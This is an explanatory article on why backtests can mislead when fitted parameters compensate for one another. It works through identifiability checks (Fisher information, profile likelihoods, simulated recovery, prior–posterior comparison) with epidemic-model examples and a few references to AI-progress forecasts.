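# Validating forecasts by backtesting when fitted parameters can trade off

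## What a backtest shows and why compensating parameters weaken it

In a backtest, also called a hindcast, a forecaster runs a model as if past results were not yet known, then compares its output with those results. Investors backtest trading strategies on old prices, meteorologists run weather models over past seasons, and epidemiologists check epidemic models against outbreaks that have ended. Backtesting saves time because forecasters can use existing records instead of waiting, for example, ten years to check a ten-year forecast.

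A good match with the past can be weak grounds for trusting a forecast when the model has compensating parameters. These are two or more parameters that offset one another, so that raising one and lowering another leaves the output almost unchanged. Many combinations of values then reproduce the same past, and some of them may imply quite different futures. Two such parameters are enough to cause this problem, and large models have many that could offset one another. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 33 parameters in one detailed model of AI progress and 8 in its own simpler one.

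### Models, settings and fitting

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns inputs, such as the date, into an output, such as the number of people who fall ill that week. Its parameters are the quantities whose values the modeller has to supply, such as a growth rate, a death rate, or the share of cases that doctors report. Whyte (2021), in *Model structures and structural identifiability*, uses "model" only for equations in which every parameter has a value, and calls the equations a "structure" before those values are set. Most writers say "model" for both. For simplicity, we do the same and call each complete list of parameter values a setting.

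Fitting, or calibration, means choosing the setting whose output comes closest to the observed data. Least-squares fitting, a common method, looks for the setting θ that minimizes the sum of squared differences, Σ [*y*(*t*) − *f*(*t*, θ)]², where *y*(*t*) is the observation at time *t* and *f*(*t*, θ) is the model's output under θ. Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models*, write that researchers in their field usually propose a model, take some parameters from the literature and fit the rest. They argue that this is unsafe without first checking whether the data could single out one setting.

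### Three kinds of agreement

A claim that a model matches the record can refer to the data used in fitting, held-out data, or results that arrived after the forecaster published. These three kinds of match deserve different amounts of trust.

Agreement with the fitting data is the weakest evidence, because the modeller chose the setting to produce it. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* points out that the errors left after fitting do not reliably indicate the errors on new data. Nor do they show whether the model is sound. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, observe that two mistaken assumptions can cancel, often undetectably, and make a faulty model look correct.

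Held-out data are past observations that the modeller uses only for testing, not for fitting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for example, divides AI models into four groups by release date. The researchers fitted a curve to the oldest group and tested it on the next, then fitted to the two oldest and tested on the third, and so on, for three tests in all. Across six benchmarks, the typical error was 0.146 when the curve used only a model's release date and 0.068 when it used a summary of the model's scores on other benchmarks. But a future model does not have those scores yet, so 0.068 measures how well benchmarks predict one another, which is only part of forecasting.

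Success on held-out data is also weaker evidence if information from those data has influenced the model. Oreskes and her co-authors describe this problem in hydrology, where the first comparison with the reserved data usually goes badly, the modellers adjust the parameters again, and the supposed test becomes further calibration. A newer version of the problem arises when language models make forecasts. *Hindcast* (2026) notes that a search tool may fetch pages from after the event, and that each new generation of models trains on more recent text. As a remedy, it proposes replaying settled prediction-market questions against a frozen archive, in which the forecasting system can see only Reddit posts older than the simulated date.

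A forecast published beforehand avoids these problems, since nobody can tune a model to results that do not yet exist. It also tests the system that people will use. *Can we create a ‘race to the top’ for weather forecasts* (2026), a proposed set of rules for forecasts aimed at small farmers, asks forecasters to disclose how their hindcasts differ from their live forecasts, partly because the weather model may change during a long series of hindcasts. However, published forecasts cannot be checked until the results arrive. For artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the relevant events are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback. Forecasters therefore rely heavily on backtests, and a model with compensating parameters can pass them all.

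### Two drivers and one record

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a measure of capability, *C*, starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year. It is the product of two drivers, A and B, which grow by constant factors *a* and *b* each year. Observers can measure *C* but neither driver on its own. After *t* years,

*C*(*t*) = *aᵗ* × *bᵗ* = (*ab*)*ᵗ*.

A modeller fits this equation to years 0 to 4 and holds out years 5 and 6. The fit requires only that *ab* = 10, so A could grow fivefold and B twofold, or A twofold and B fivefold.

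| | A fivefold, B twofold | A twofold, B fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Level in year 5 (held out) | 3,125 × 32 = 100,000 | 32 × 3,125 = 100,000 |
| Level in year 6 (held out) | 15,625 × 64 = 1,000,000 | 64 × 15,625 = 1,000,000 |
| Gain over the next three years if both drivers keep growing | 125 × 8 = 1,000 | 8 × 125 = 1,000 |
| Gain over the next three years if A stops | 8 | 125 |
| Years to a thousandfold gain if A stops | about 10 | about 4.3 |

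Once A stops, only B multiplies capability, so the gain after *n* years is *bⁿ*. Setting *bⁿ* = 1,000 and taking base-10 logarithms gives *n* = 3 / log *b*. The last row comes from this formula, which gives 3 / 0.301 = 9.97 years for *b* = 2 and 3 / 0.699 = 4.29 years for *b* = 5.

Other settings fit the data equally well. If both drivers grow by a factor of √10 (about 3.16) a year, the thousandfold gain takes six years. If B accounts for all the growth, it takes three years, and if B does not grow at all, capability never rises again. Seven perfect observations, two of them held out, are therefore consistent with every answer from three years to never. The answers differ less when the change is milder. If A's yearly factor falls only to its square root, the thousandfold gain takes about 4.6 years in the left column and 3.5 in the right.

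Publishing the forecast in advance would not help by itself. Suppose the modeller announces in year 6 that capability will grow tenfold by year 7. If A keeps growing, both settings pass. The outcome favours one setting only if A stops growing that year, because capability then grows twofold under one setting and fivefold under the other.

### When the trade-off does harm

The record in the example determines the product *ab*, but not *a* and *b* separately. That is enough to forecast a world in which both drivers continue, because the forecast uses only the product. If A stops, however, the forecast depends on *b*, which the record does not determine. The trade-off therefore does harm only when the forecast depends on something the past data left undetermined. To check for this, a forecaster can compute the forecast from every parameter setting that fits the past about equally well. If the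 forecasts agree, the trade-off is harmless for that purpose.

In *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, Kao and Eisenberg (2018) fitted six parameters to weekly dengue cases from the 2010 outbreak in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The rate at which mosquitoes infect people and the rate at which people infect mosquitoes could offset each other, as could the rate at which mosquitoes produce larvae and the rate at which the larvae disappear. The basic reproduction number (the number of new cases that one infected person causes in a population without immunity) hardly changed across a wide range of the two infection rates, so it could be estimated without knowing either rate precisely. Two parameter settings with very similar fits gave 1.30 and 1.33.

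Kao and Eisenberg then simulated a control programme that removes a tenth of the immature mosquitoes each day. The outbreak barely shrank under one parameter setting and died out early under the other. The fitted larval loss rates suggest why. In the first setting the rate is 4.18 per day, so adding 0.1 makes little difference. In the second it is 0.15 per day, so adding 0.1 raises it by two-thirds. The forecast therefore depended on a rate that the case counts had not determined.

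The condition often matters when there is an intervention. Whyte recounts a cancer example from Cox and Huber, in which two parameter settings matched a patient's counts of malignant cells equally well but diverged once the patient's exposure to carcinogens fell. Whyte adds that the same ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to fill gaps within the observed period. It can also cause problems without an intervention, if the forecast concerns a quantity that nobody measures. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) studied a model with unobserved, asymptomatic carriers. They shifted the parameters by 30 per cent along the direction that least affects the measured curves. In one configuration, both the measured and the unmeasured curves changed little. In another, the measured curves again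 changed little, but the unmeasured ones moved a long way. Wide uncertainty about parameters is therefore a poor indicator of wide uncertainty about a forecast.

*Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) rightly argues that predictions can be precise despite very uncertain parameters, as long as the uncertainty lies along directions that barely change the model's behaviour. But such models predict well when the predictions interpolate among observed data, as *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) explains. A forecast of what happens when a driver stops is not an interpolation if that driver has never stopped before. This strengthens the case for Armstrong's advice, in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001), to evaluate forecasting methods in the situations for which people will use them.

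### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if the data can pin down its value. The term has two senses, which differ in the data they assume.

Structural identifiability assumes perfect data and a correct model. Hamelin and colleagues, who trace the term to a 1970 paper by Bellman and Åström, define it as requiring any two different parameter settings to produce different outputs at some moment. In the two-driver example, *a* and *b* fail this requirement because fivefold times twofold and twofold times fivefold give the same *C* at every moment, so even perfect measurements could not separate them. The product *ab* meets the requirement, and Kao and Eisenberg call such a product an identifiable combination.

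Practical identifiability depends on the data that modellers actually have, with their errors and gaps. Suppose that A had once paused for a month, on a known date. Capability would have risen by 6 per cent during that month if B doubles each year, and by 14 per cent if B grows fivefold. Perfect data would be enough to tell which growth rate is right. But with six measurements before the pause and six after, each with a typical error of 20 per cent, the estimated rise during the pause would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points, even if the tenfold trend were known exactly. That is more than the 8-point difference between the two cases. Six hundred measurements on each side would reduce the uncertainty to about 1 point.

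The threshold for practical identifiability is partly a matter of choice. According to *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025), the term still has no universally accepted mathematical definition. Structural identifiability is necessary for practical identifiability but not sufficient. The dengue model was structurally identifiable, but none of its six fitted parameters was practically identifiable from the case counts alone. Adding simulated mosquito counts barely helped, even when they contained no noise.

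More informative data of the same type can resolve a practical failure, as *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains, but a structural failure calls for a different measurement or a different model. In the two-driver example, measuring A separately would be enough, because if A grows fivefold, B must grow by a factor of 10 / 5 = 2. Without such a measurement, the fitting software may still return a single estimate. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists assuming that such an estimate is unique as a common mistake.

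### The difference from overfitting

Overfitting is a better-known reason that a model can match past data but forecast poorly. An overfitted model fits the noise in its fitting data, the accidental errors that will not recur, so it usually fails on held-out data.

In the tenfold trend example, suppose the five observations from years 0 to 4 alternate between 26 per cent above the trend and 21 per cent below it, which is 0.1 up or down in base-10 logarithms. A fourth-degree polynomial for the logarithm of capability has five parameters and passes through all five points, but it predicts about 126 million for year 5, where the trend value is 100,000. Comparing this prediction with the held-out observation reveals the error. The two-driver model, with its starting level fitted as well, misses all five points slightly and predicts about 105,000 for year 5. It makes the same prediction whether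 A grows fivefold and B twofold or the reverse. The backtest that rejects the polynomial accepts both of these settings, because neither fits the noise.

Simplifying the model, the standard remedy for overfitting, does not solve this problem either. A modeller could replace *a* and *b* with a single growth factor of ten, which would remove the ambiguity from the equations and leave the held-out errors unchanged. But the model could then no longer be used to predict what happens if A stops, because using a single factor means assuming that both drivers will keep growing as they have.

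## Finding out which parameters the past data cannot separate

Modellers have five main checks for parameters that can offset one another. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work, which uses only the model's equations, because others can require more than a hundred thousand refits.

### Two epidemics that begin alike

The first weeks of an epidemic provide a simple test case. The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. If *S* and *I* are the susceptible and infectious shares, *b* is the infection rate and *g* is the recovery rate, then

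d*S*/d*t* = −*bSI* and d*I*/d*t* = *bSI* − *gI*.

At first almost everyone is susceptible, so *S* is close to 1 and the infectious share grows as *I*(0)e^((*b*−*g*)*t*). The early record therefore depends on *b* and *g* only through their difference. Two very different diseases can produce it:

| | *b* = 0.3, *g* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.7, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
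| Average infectious period | 10 days | 2 days |
| Basic reproduction number, *b*/*g* | 3 | 1.4 |
| Largest share infectious at once | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 94% | 51% |

The last row comes from solving *z* = 1 − e^(−(*b*/*g*)*z*), where *z* is the share of people who ever catch the disease. Counting new infections instead of current ones multiplies the early curve by *b*, but this does not help separate *b* from *g* if the number of initial infections, or the share of cases that doctors report, is also unknown.

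The two epidemics' growth rates diverge later, as fewer people remain susceptible. When 0.1 per cent of the population is infectious, the epidemics grow at 0.200 and 0.198 a day, a difference that ordinary reporting errors would hide. At 1 per cent, the rates are 0.195 and 0.174.

### Look for changes that leave the output the same

The modeller starts with algebra, because no amount of fitting can remove a trade-off built into the equations. They look for ways to rescale, shift or swap parameters that leave every predicted observation unchanged. In the two-driver example, the predicted observations stay the same if one growth factor is multiplied by a constant and the other is divided by it.

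*Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen, 2026) does this for the SEIR model, which adds a group of exposed people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. If officials detect an unknown share of infectious people, halving both that share and the transmission coefficient while doubling the number of people in every group leaves the reported counts unchanged. The counts alone therefore cannot determine how large the outbreak is.

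They also describe a swap that is harder to spot. Eliminating the unobserved groups from the equations leaves a single equation for the number of infectious people. The rate α at which exposed people become infectious and the rate γ at which infectious people recover enter this equation only as α + γ and αγ. Swapping values of 0.3 and 0.1 changes neither the sum nor the product, so the curve stays the same if the starting numbers change to match. In their example, the initial susceptible share would have to rise from 0.7 to 2.1 times the population, which is impossible. In *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models*, Chen, Rapti and colleagues (2024) found the same swap in a population of 9,039, where the second solution required −21,077 recovered people. An optimiser can return such a solution unless someone sets limits.

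The algebra can also show which quantities the data can still determine. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen found that when the reporting share is unknown, the effective reproduction number (the number of people each case infects given current immunity) is still identifiable, but the basic reproduction number is not.

Software can do the elimination for small models but may fail on larger ones. Chen and colleagues tried two packages on a nine-parameter model that predicts deaths from COVID-19. One reported that only one parameter was identifiable, and the other returned nothing. The researchers got a full answer only after rewriting the model in terms of combined parameters.

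Rewriting a model can, however, make an identifiable parameter appear unidentifiable. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, give the example d*C*/d*t* = *rC*^α, where *C* is the cumulative number of cases and α is now an exponent. Existing software cannot handle the fractional power, so they introduced a new variable to remove it. If that variable stands for *C*^α, *r* appears unidentifiable, because doubling *r* and halving the variable leaves the output unchanged. The original model excludes such solutions, but the rewritten one allows them because it no longer requires the variable to equal *C*^α. The problem disappears if the variable stands for *rC*^α instead.

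The SIR model passes structural tests because they assume perfect data. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with such data, daily counts from before the peak are enough to estimate *b* and *g* uniquely. The difference between growth rates of 0.200 and 0.198 is enough for the algebra, but real data would rarely reveal it.

### Measure how sharply the fit worsens

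The next check measures how quickly the fit worsens in each direction around the best setting. A direction in which it hardly worsens is called a flat direction. The usual tool is the Fisher information matrix, which combines the sensitivity of the predictions to each parameter with the size of the measurement errors. The modeller calculates the rate at which each predicted observation changes with each parameter and puts these rates in a table *J*, with one row per observation and one column per parameter. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the matrix is *J*ᵀ*J*/σ². For a model that fits closely, this matrix is proportional to the curvature of the sum of squared errors.

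Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combined change of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the data resist that change. In the early epidemic, the logarithm of the infectious share is log *I*(0) + (*b* − *g*)*t*. Suppose *I*(0) is known. Raising *b* slightly then raises the logarithm in proportion to *t*, and raising *g* lowers it by the same amount, so the matrix is

(Σ*t*²/σ²) × [1, −1; −1, 1],

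where the semicolon separates the two rows. One eigenvector raises *b* and lowers *g* equally, with eigenvalue 2Σ*t*²/σ². The other raises both equally, with eigenvalue zero. With measurements on days 1 to 10, each with an error of about 10 per cent, Σ*t*² is 385 and the eigenvalues are 77,000 and 0. The data determine *b* − *g* to within about 0.005 a day and contain no information about *b* + *g*.

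Varying one parameter at a time would miss this. If *b* is held at 0.3, the same ten measurements appear to determine *g* to within 0.005 as well, because *b* cannot change to compensate for a change in *g*.

A flat direction can involve parameters that do not look related. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* includes the example θ₁ + θ₂*t*² + θ₃[(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) + 2]. The bracket equals 2 at *t* = 1, 2 and 3, so observations at those times determine only θ₂ and the sum θ₁ + 2θ₃. Setting (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) to (1, 1, 1) or (3, 1, 0) gives the same values at all three times, but 25 and 19 respectively at *t* = 4. In the paper's analysis, one of the three eigenvalues was effectively zero, and profile likelihoods confirmed that only θ₂ was identifiable on its own.

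This check takes little computation because the modeller needs the sensitivities at only one set of parameter values and can compute them alongside the model. For an SEIR model with three equations and six unknowns, Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen solved 21 equations together. A shortcut is to convert the matrix into correlations between pairs of estimates, but *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model* (2024) points out that this only compares parameters two at a time. If the initial susceptible share is also unknown, early growth depends on *bS*(0) − *g*, so *b*, *S*(0) and *g* can offset one another without any pair having a correlation close to 1 or −1.

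In realistic models, the smallest eigenvalue is rarely exactly zero, so analysts need a threshold for what counts as small. The framework uses 10⁻⁴. A suitable threshold depends on the parameters' units, since expressing all rates per week instead of per day divides every eigenvalue by 49. Using the logarithms of positive parameters removes this dependence.

A more serious limitation is that the matrix describes only the neighbourhood of one setting. In the two-driver example, the equally good fits lie along a curved ridge where *ab* = 10. At *a* = 5 and *b* = 2, the flat direction is a straight line that lowers *b* by 0.4 for each unit added to *a*. At *a* = 8, this line gives *b* = 0.8 and a product of 6.4, which fits badly, while the ridge is at *b* = 1.25. Someone who checked a few points along the line could conclude that the data constrain *a* fairly tightly, although *a* can vary without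 limit along the ridge. Logarithms help here too, because they turn the ridge into the straight line log *a* + log *b* = 1.

A local method also cannot detect a second solution far away, such as the SEIR swap. Even near the right solution, it may miss problems caused by noise. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of removing the swap: fixing the initial number of susceptible people at its true value, or confining it to a range. The largest gap between the logarithms of successive eigenvalues was similar, at 5.2 and 5.72. Yet when they confined the number to a range, the middle half of the estimates of one rate excluded the true value under all four fitting methods. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, likewise argue that sensitivity-based methods understate uncertainty early in an outbreak, when the fit responds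 to the parameters in a strongly nonlinear way.

### Refit everything else around one parameter

Profile likelihoods can follow a curved ridge because they refit the other parameters at every step. The likelihood of a setting is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data under that setting. *A note on tools for prediction under uncertainty and identifiability* (2020) introduces profiles for cases in which a whole surface of settings fits equally well. Statisticians had used them since at least the 1980s, and Raue and colleagues applied them to identifiability in biological models in 2009. The procedure has five steps:

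1. Find the best overall fit and note its log-likelihood.
2. Move one parameter a little way from its best value and hold it there.
3. Refit all the other parameters and note the new log-likelihood.
4. Repeat in small steps in both directions, until the fit is clearly worse or the parameter reaches the edge of its plausible range.
5. Plot the results, then do the same for every other parameter.

For an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval, modellers usually keep the values at which the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum.

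A completely flat profile means that the other parameters can fully compensate for any change in this one. In the early epidemic, holding *g* at 0.1 gives a refitted *b* of 0.3, and holding it at 0.5 gives 0.7, with no loss of fit. Plotting the refitted *b* against *g* gives a straight line with slope 1, which shows that *b* compensates for a change in *g* by changing by the same amount. Modellers should therefore keep the refitted values as well as the profile.

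A one-sided profile crosses the cut-off in one direction but levels off before reaching it in the other, so the data give only a lower or an upper limit. This often happens when the final size of an epidemic is estimated before its peak. The cases so far rule out small values, but very large ones may fit equally well.

A closed profile crosses the cut-off on both sides and gives a finite confidence interval. Chen and colleagues, citing the 2009 work, define a parameter as practically identifiable when its confidence interval is finite. This definition is lenient, because an interval from 2 to 29 days for the infectious period would meet it. The interval is also calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

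The main drawback of profiling is the number of refits. A model with 33 parameters and 20 points per profile needs 660, or 6,600 if each is repeated from ten starting points. Skipping the extra starts is risky, because optimisers move slowly along flat directions and may stop too soon. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the optimiser stops at *b* = 0.6 instead of continuing to 0.7. The predicted growth rate is then 0.1 instead of 0.2, the fit looks poor, and the profile appears to close, which can make an unidentifiable parameter look well determined. Starting each refit from the solution at the neighbouring point helps, as does repeating suspicious points with a different algorithm. If any refit improves on the supposed best fit, the modeller should start the profile again from the new best fit.

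### Simulate data and try to recover the parameters

A simulation can test the whole fitting procedure, including the optimiser. The modeller chooses parameter values, generates data from them, adds realistic noise and fits the model as if the values were unknown. After many repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how well data of that kind determine each parameter.

Melikechi and colleagues did this for an epidemic in a population of ten million, with *b* = 0.21 and *g* = 0.07. They simulated 1,000 sets of daily infections up to about the peak on day 120. The estimates fell along a narrow line on which *b* − *g* was nearly constant, but the estimated basic reproduction number ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, when the true value was 3. If *b* − *g* is 0.14, those extremes imply average infectious periods of about 6 and 29 days. The simulated noise had a standard deviation of about 31,600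 cases a day, which is about 15 per cent of daily infections at the peak but twice the daily infections on day 80. Cleaner data would narrow the range, though Melikechi and colleagues showed mathematically that shifting both rates by the same amount changes the early curve least.

In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) tested eight growth and epidemic models with different noise levels, record lengths and sets of fitted parameters. They simulated 500 data sets for each combination and calculated a confidence interval for each data set by bootstrapping, which means generating 300 further data sets from the fitted model and refitting the model to each one. In the SIR model, early case data determined the infection rate well when it was the only unknown. When the recovery rate was also unknown, both estimates became more uncertain, especially that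 of the recovery rate.

By the end of the longest records, most of the intervals were narrow, with the upper limit typically less than 26 per cent above the lower one in 104 of 135 cases. But in 27 of those 104, the intervals contained the true value in fewer than 90 per cent of the simulations, rather than the intended 95 per cent. Karami and colleagues fitted the same model that generated the simulated data, so errors in the model cannot explain the shortfall. A narrow interval is weak evidence unless simulations also show that it usually contains the true value.

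They then fitted an SEIR model with unreported infections to daily influenza cases from San Francisco in 1918. When they assumed Poisson noise, in which the variance equals the mean, the upper limit for the reported share of cases was 1.8 times the lower limit after 20 days and 1.02 times after 63. When they allowed the counts to vary more, the share was still well determined after 63 days, but the lower limit for the recovery rate reached zero. So whether the full outbreak determined the recovery rate depended on the assumed noise. Limits on the search can also make a parameter look well determined. In a simpler growth model of the same outbreak, Karami and colleagues restricted the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000 cases, so its interval had to be narrow.

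The choice of fitting method also matters. Chen and colleagues fitted an SEIR model to simulated counts with 5 per cent noise. Extending the data from 20 days to 30, which added the peak, greatly improved the least-squares estimate of the rate at which exposed people become infectious. The other methods' estimates improved more gradually. With only 20 days of data, two of these other methods predicted the epidemic well despite estimating that rate poorly.

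#### When the optimiser causes the result

A simulation test can mislead even when the data contain no noise. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen fitted four unknowns of the SEIR model to 50 exact daily values, starting from a million combinations of α and γ. They set the other two starting values midway between the true solution and its swapped counterpart. About 80 per cent of the runs ended at the swapped solution, including many that began close to the true rates. Others stopped because the optimiser was progressing too slowly. A modeller who tried only a few starts could easily conclude that the wrong solution was the only one. Requiring α to exceed γ may not help, since the optimiser can stop at the limit and return equal values for the two.

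Their remedy was to fit α + γ and αγ instead of the separate rates. The fit then reached the same answer from every starting point, though the data still did not determine which value was α and which was γ. When they fitted all six unknowns, just under 80 per cent of starts succeeded, rising to about 90 per cent with exact sensitivities. The remaining failures come from the numerical method, since the reformulated model has a unique solution.

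An optimiser can also make a test look too successful. Liyanage and colleagues fitted growth models to outbreaks of mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola, then simulated 1,000 data sets at each of four noise levels. They judged every model practically identifiable. Yet with 20 per cent noise, one model's average error in the final size of the mpox outbreak was only 0.002 per cent, and with 1 per cent noise, the reported errors for a COVID-19 model were exactly zero. These figures are hard to believe, because averaging 30 independent measurements with 20 per cent errors still leaves an error of nearly 4 per cent. Liyanage and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The optimiser may have started at the true values and stopped almost immediately, or the noise may have been 0.2 cases instead of 20 per cent. Either way, the results are poor evidence that data from real outbreaks can determine these parameters.

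Hamelin and colleagues also warn that recovering known parameters from simulated data is not always a safe check. Starting the fit far from the true values makes the check more demanding, as does adding realistic noise. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) notes that modellers usually add an independent error to each observation. But chance events early in a real epidemic can affect the rest of it, including the timing and height of the peak. Parameters that can be recovered from data with independent errors may therefore still be hard to estimate from a real outbreak.

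### Compare beliefs before and after the data

Bayesian modellers can also compare a parameter's probability distribution before taking the data into account (the prior) with its distribution afterwards (the posterior). If the two are nearly the same, the data added little to what the modeller had already assumed about the parameter.

Case and colleagues measured how well each quantity could be learned during a simulated SIR outbreak. For each one, they took the logarithm of how many times more probable the true value became, then averaged the result over many noisy versions of the data. In their main example, they used 30 days of daily counts of infectious people to estimate the infection rate, the recovery rate and the initial susceptible share. After five days, the true growth rate was more than 25 times as probable as before. The infection rate remained the least well determined. The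 basic reproduction number and the final size of the outbreak were also hard to learn, even though both summarise the whole epidemic.

They then varied the true infection rate and susceptible share, using data up to just after the peak. In a quarter of these cases, the true susceptible share became slightly less probable on average, so a posterior can move away from the true value.

The comparison can take a lot of computation. Case and colleagues avoided fitting a full posterior to each data set, but still used 3,000 simulated data sets and 60,000 parameter draws for each calculation. Chen and colleagues found Bayesian sampling more robust but slower than methods that return a single best estimate.

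Its results also depend on the prior. Suppose *b* and *g* are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and early cases then show that *b* − *g* is 0.2. The posterior for *b* runs from 0.2 to 1 and that for *g* from 0 to 0.8. Both distributions have narrowed only because the line *b* − *g* = 0.2 meets the edges of the allowed range. Every point on that line is still equally probable, which is visible only when the two parameters are plotted together.

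An informative prior can hide the trade-off more completely. If clinical studies put *g* at 0.1 ± 0.01, the early cases give a posterior for *b* of about 0.3 ± 0.01. Most of this precision comes from the clinical studies, although it appears to come from the case counts. One sign of this is that the posterior for *g* is the same as its prior. Another test is to refit with a wider prior. Doubling the uncertainty about *g* would nearly double the uncertainty about *b*, but would leave the estimate of *b* − *g* unchanged.

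## Checking whether the trade-off changes the forecast

Once a modeller has found a flat direction, the next step is to check whether moving along it changes the forecast. In the early epidemic, where the case counts determine only *b* − *g*, changing *b* and *g* by the same amount barely affects a forecast of next week's cases. It affects a forecast of what happens if people halve their contacts much more, because this halves the infection rate *b* and leaves the recovery rate *g* unchanged, so the growth rate becomes *b*/2 − *g*. The outbreak would then still grow at 0.05 a day if *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, but shrink at 0.15 a day if *b* = 0.7 and *g* = 0.5.

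### Calculate the forecast's uncertainty

For a first estimate, the modeller can reuse the Fisher information matrix, here called *F*. Let *z* be the forecast and ∇*z* its gradient, which lists how fast the forecast changes with each parameter. The variance of the forecast (the square of its typical error) is approximately

Var(*z*) ≈ ∇*z*ᵀ *F*⁻¹ ∇*z*.

The diagonal entries of the inverse matrix *F*⁻¹ are the approximate variances of the parameter estimates, and the off-diagonal entries are their approximate covariances. A covariance is negative when overestimates of one parameter tend to come with underestimates of the other.

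Suppose a model has two parameters, *p* and *q*. The data determine their sum to within 0.01 but their difference only to within 1, and the two errors are independent. Each parameter then has an error of about 0.5, and the inverse matrix is

[0.250025, −0.249975; −0.249975, 0.250025].

A forecast of *p* + *q* has the gradient (1, 1), so its variance is the sum of all four entries of the covariance matrix, 0.0001, and its error is 0.01. A forecast of *p* + *q*/2 is much less certain because it equals ¾(*p* + *q*) + ¼(*p* − *q*), which has an error of √(0.0075² + 0.25²), or about 0.25. Ignoring the covariances and using only each parameter's error of 0.5 would give the first forecast an error of about 0.7, which is 70 times too large.

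The same formula can be written as a sum over the eigenvectors *v* of *F*, with eigenvalues λ:

Var(*z*) ≈ Σ (∇*z* · *v*)² / λ.

The variance of the forecast is a sum over directions, where each term is the squared slope of the forecast along that direction divided by the direction's eigenvalue. A flat direction has a small eigenvalue, so it adds little only if the forecast hardly changes along it. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, *F* has no inverse, and the data determine the forecast only if its slope in that direction is also zero. Some software substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which leaves such directions out of the sum and so treats unlimited uncertainty as zero. For the ten early measurements in the previous section, with eigenvalues of 77,000 and 0, this would give an error of only 0.004 a day for the growth rate after people halve their contacts, although the data allow any value of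 0.1 or less.

Checking only the flattest direction is also risky. In an epidemic model with unobserved, asymptomatic carriers, Gallo and colleagues calculated how far the unmeasured curves move per unit of parameter change in that direction. The result was 0.012 in a configuration where they judged the unmeasured curves predictable, and 0.36 in one where they did not. But they also calculated the most that the unmeasured curves can move, in any parameter direction, per unit of movement in the measured ones. This was 34 in the configuration they had judged predictable and 29 in the other. The second measure is more relevant to a forecaster because errors in the data can push the estimates in any direction that keeps the fit acceptable.

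The variance formula treats the forecast as a straight-line function of the parameters, which can be a poor approximation. In the two-driver example, the time to a thousandfold gain after A stops is 3 / log *b* years. Suppose separate evidence gives an estimate of 0.30 for log *b*, with a standard error of 0.10. The formula then gives a forecast of 10 years with a standard error of 3.3 years, so the 95 per cent interval is 3.5 to 16.5 years. The 95 per cent interval for log *b* is 0.104 to 0.496, and putting its endpoints into 3 / log *b* gives 6 to 29 years.

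### Why loosely determined models can still predict well

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined how far loosely determined parameters spoil predictions, using 17 published models with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. They call a model "sloppy" if the eigenvalues of its sensitivity matrix spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten and its eigenvectors mix many parameters. All 17 models were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. In those 16 models, the parameters could therefore change more than a thousand times as much in the flattest direction as in the steepest for the same loss of fit.

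More data of the same kind would not easily fix this. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that even with 100 measurements per parameter, each with a 10 per cent error, most of the models would still have many parameters uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

Their main evidence about predictions comes from a model of growth-factor signalling in rat cells. Brown and colleagues had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, but the 95 per cent interval for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. One prediction was for the activity of a protein, ERK, after researchers blocked one branch of the signalling network. So moving the parameters along a flat direction does not always change the forecast for an intervention.

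Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how well someone would have to measure the parameters directly to predict ERK activity with similar precision. In the model, 24 parameters affect ERK activity, and all of them would have to be known to within 25 per cent. For about 18 of the 24, knowing just that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range would probably make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were known to within 25 per cent. The prediction would be worse even though each parameter would be known better than after the original fit, because the errors left by a joint fit offset one another, like those in *p* and *q*, and errors in separate measurements do not.

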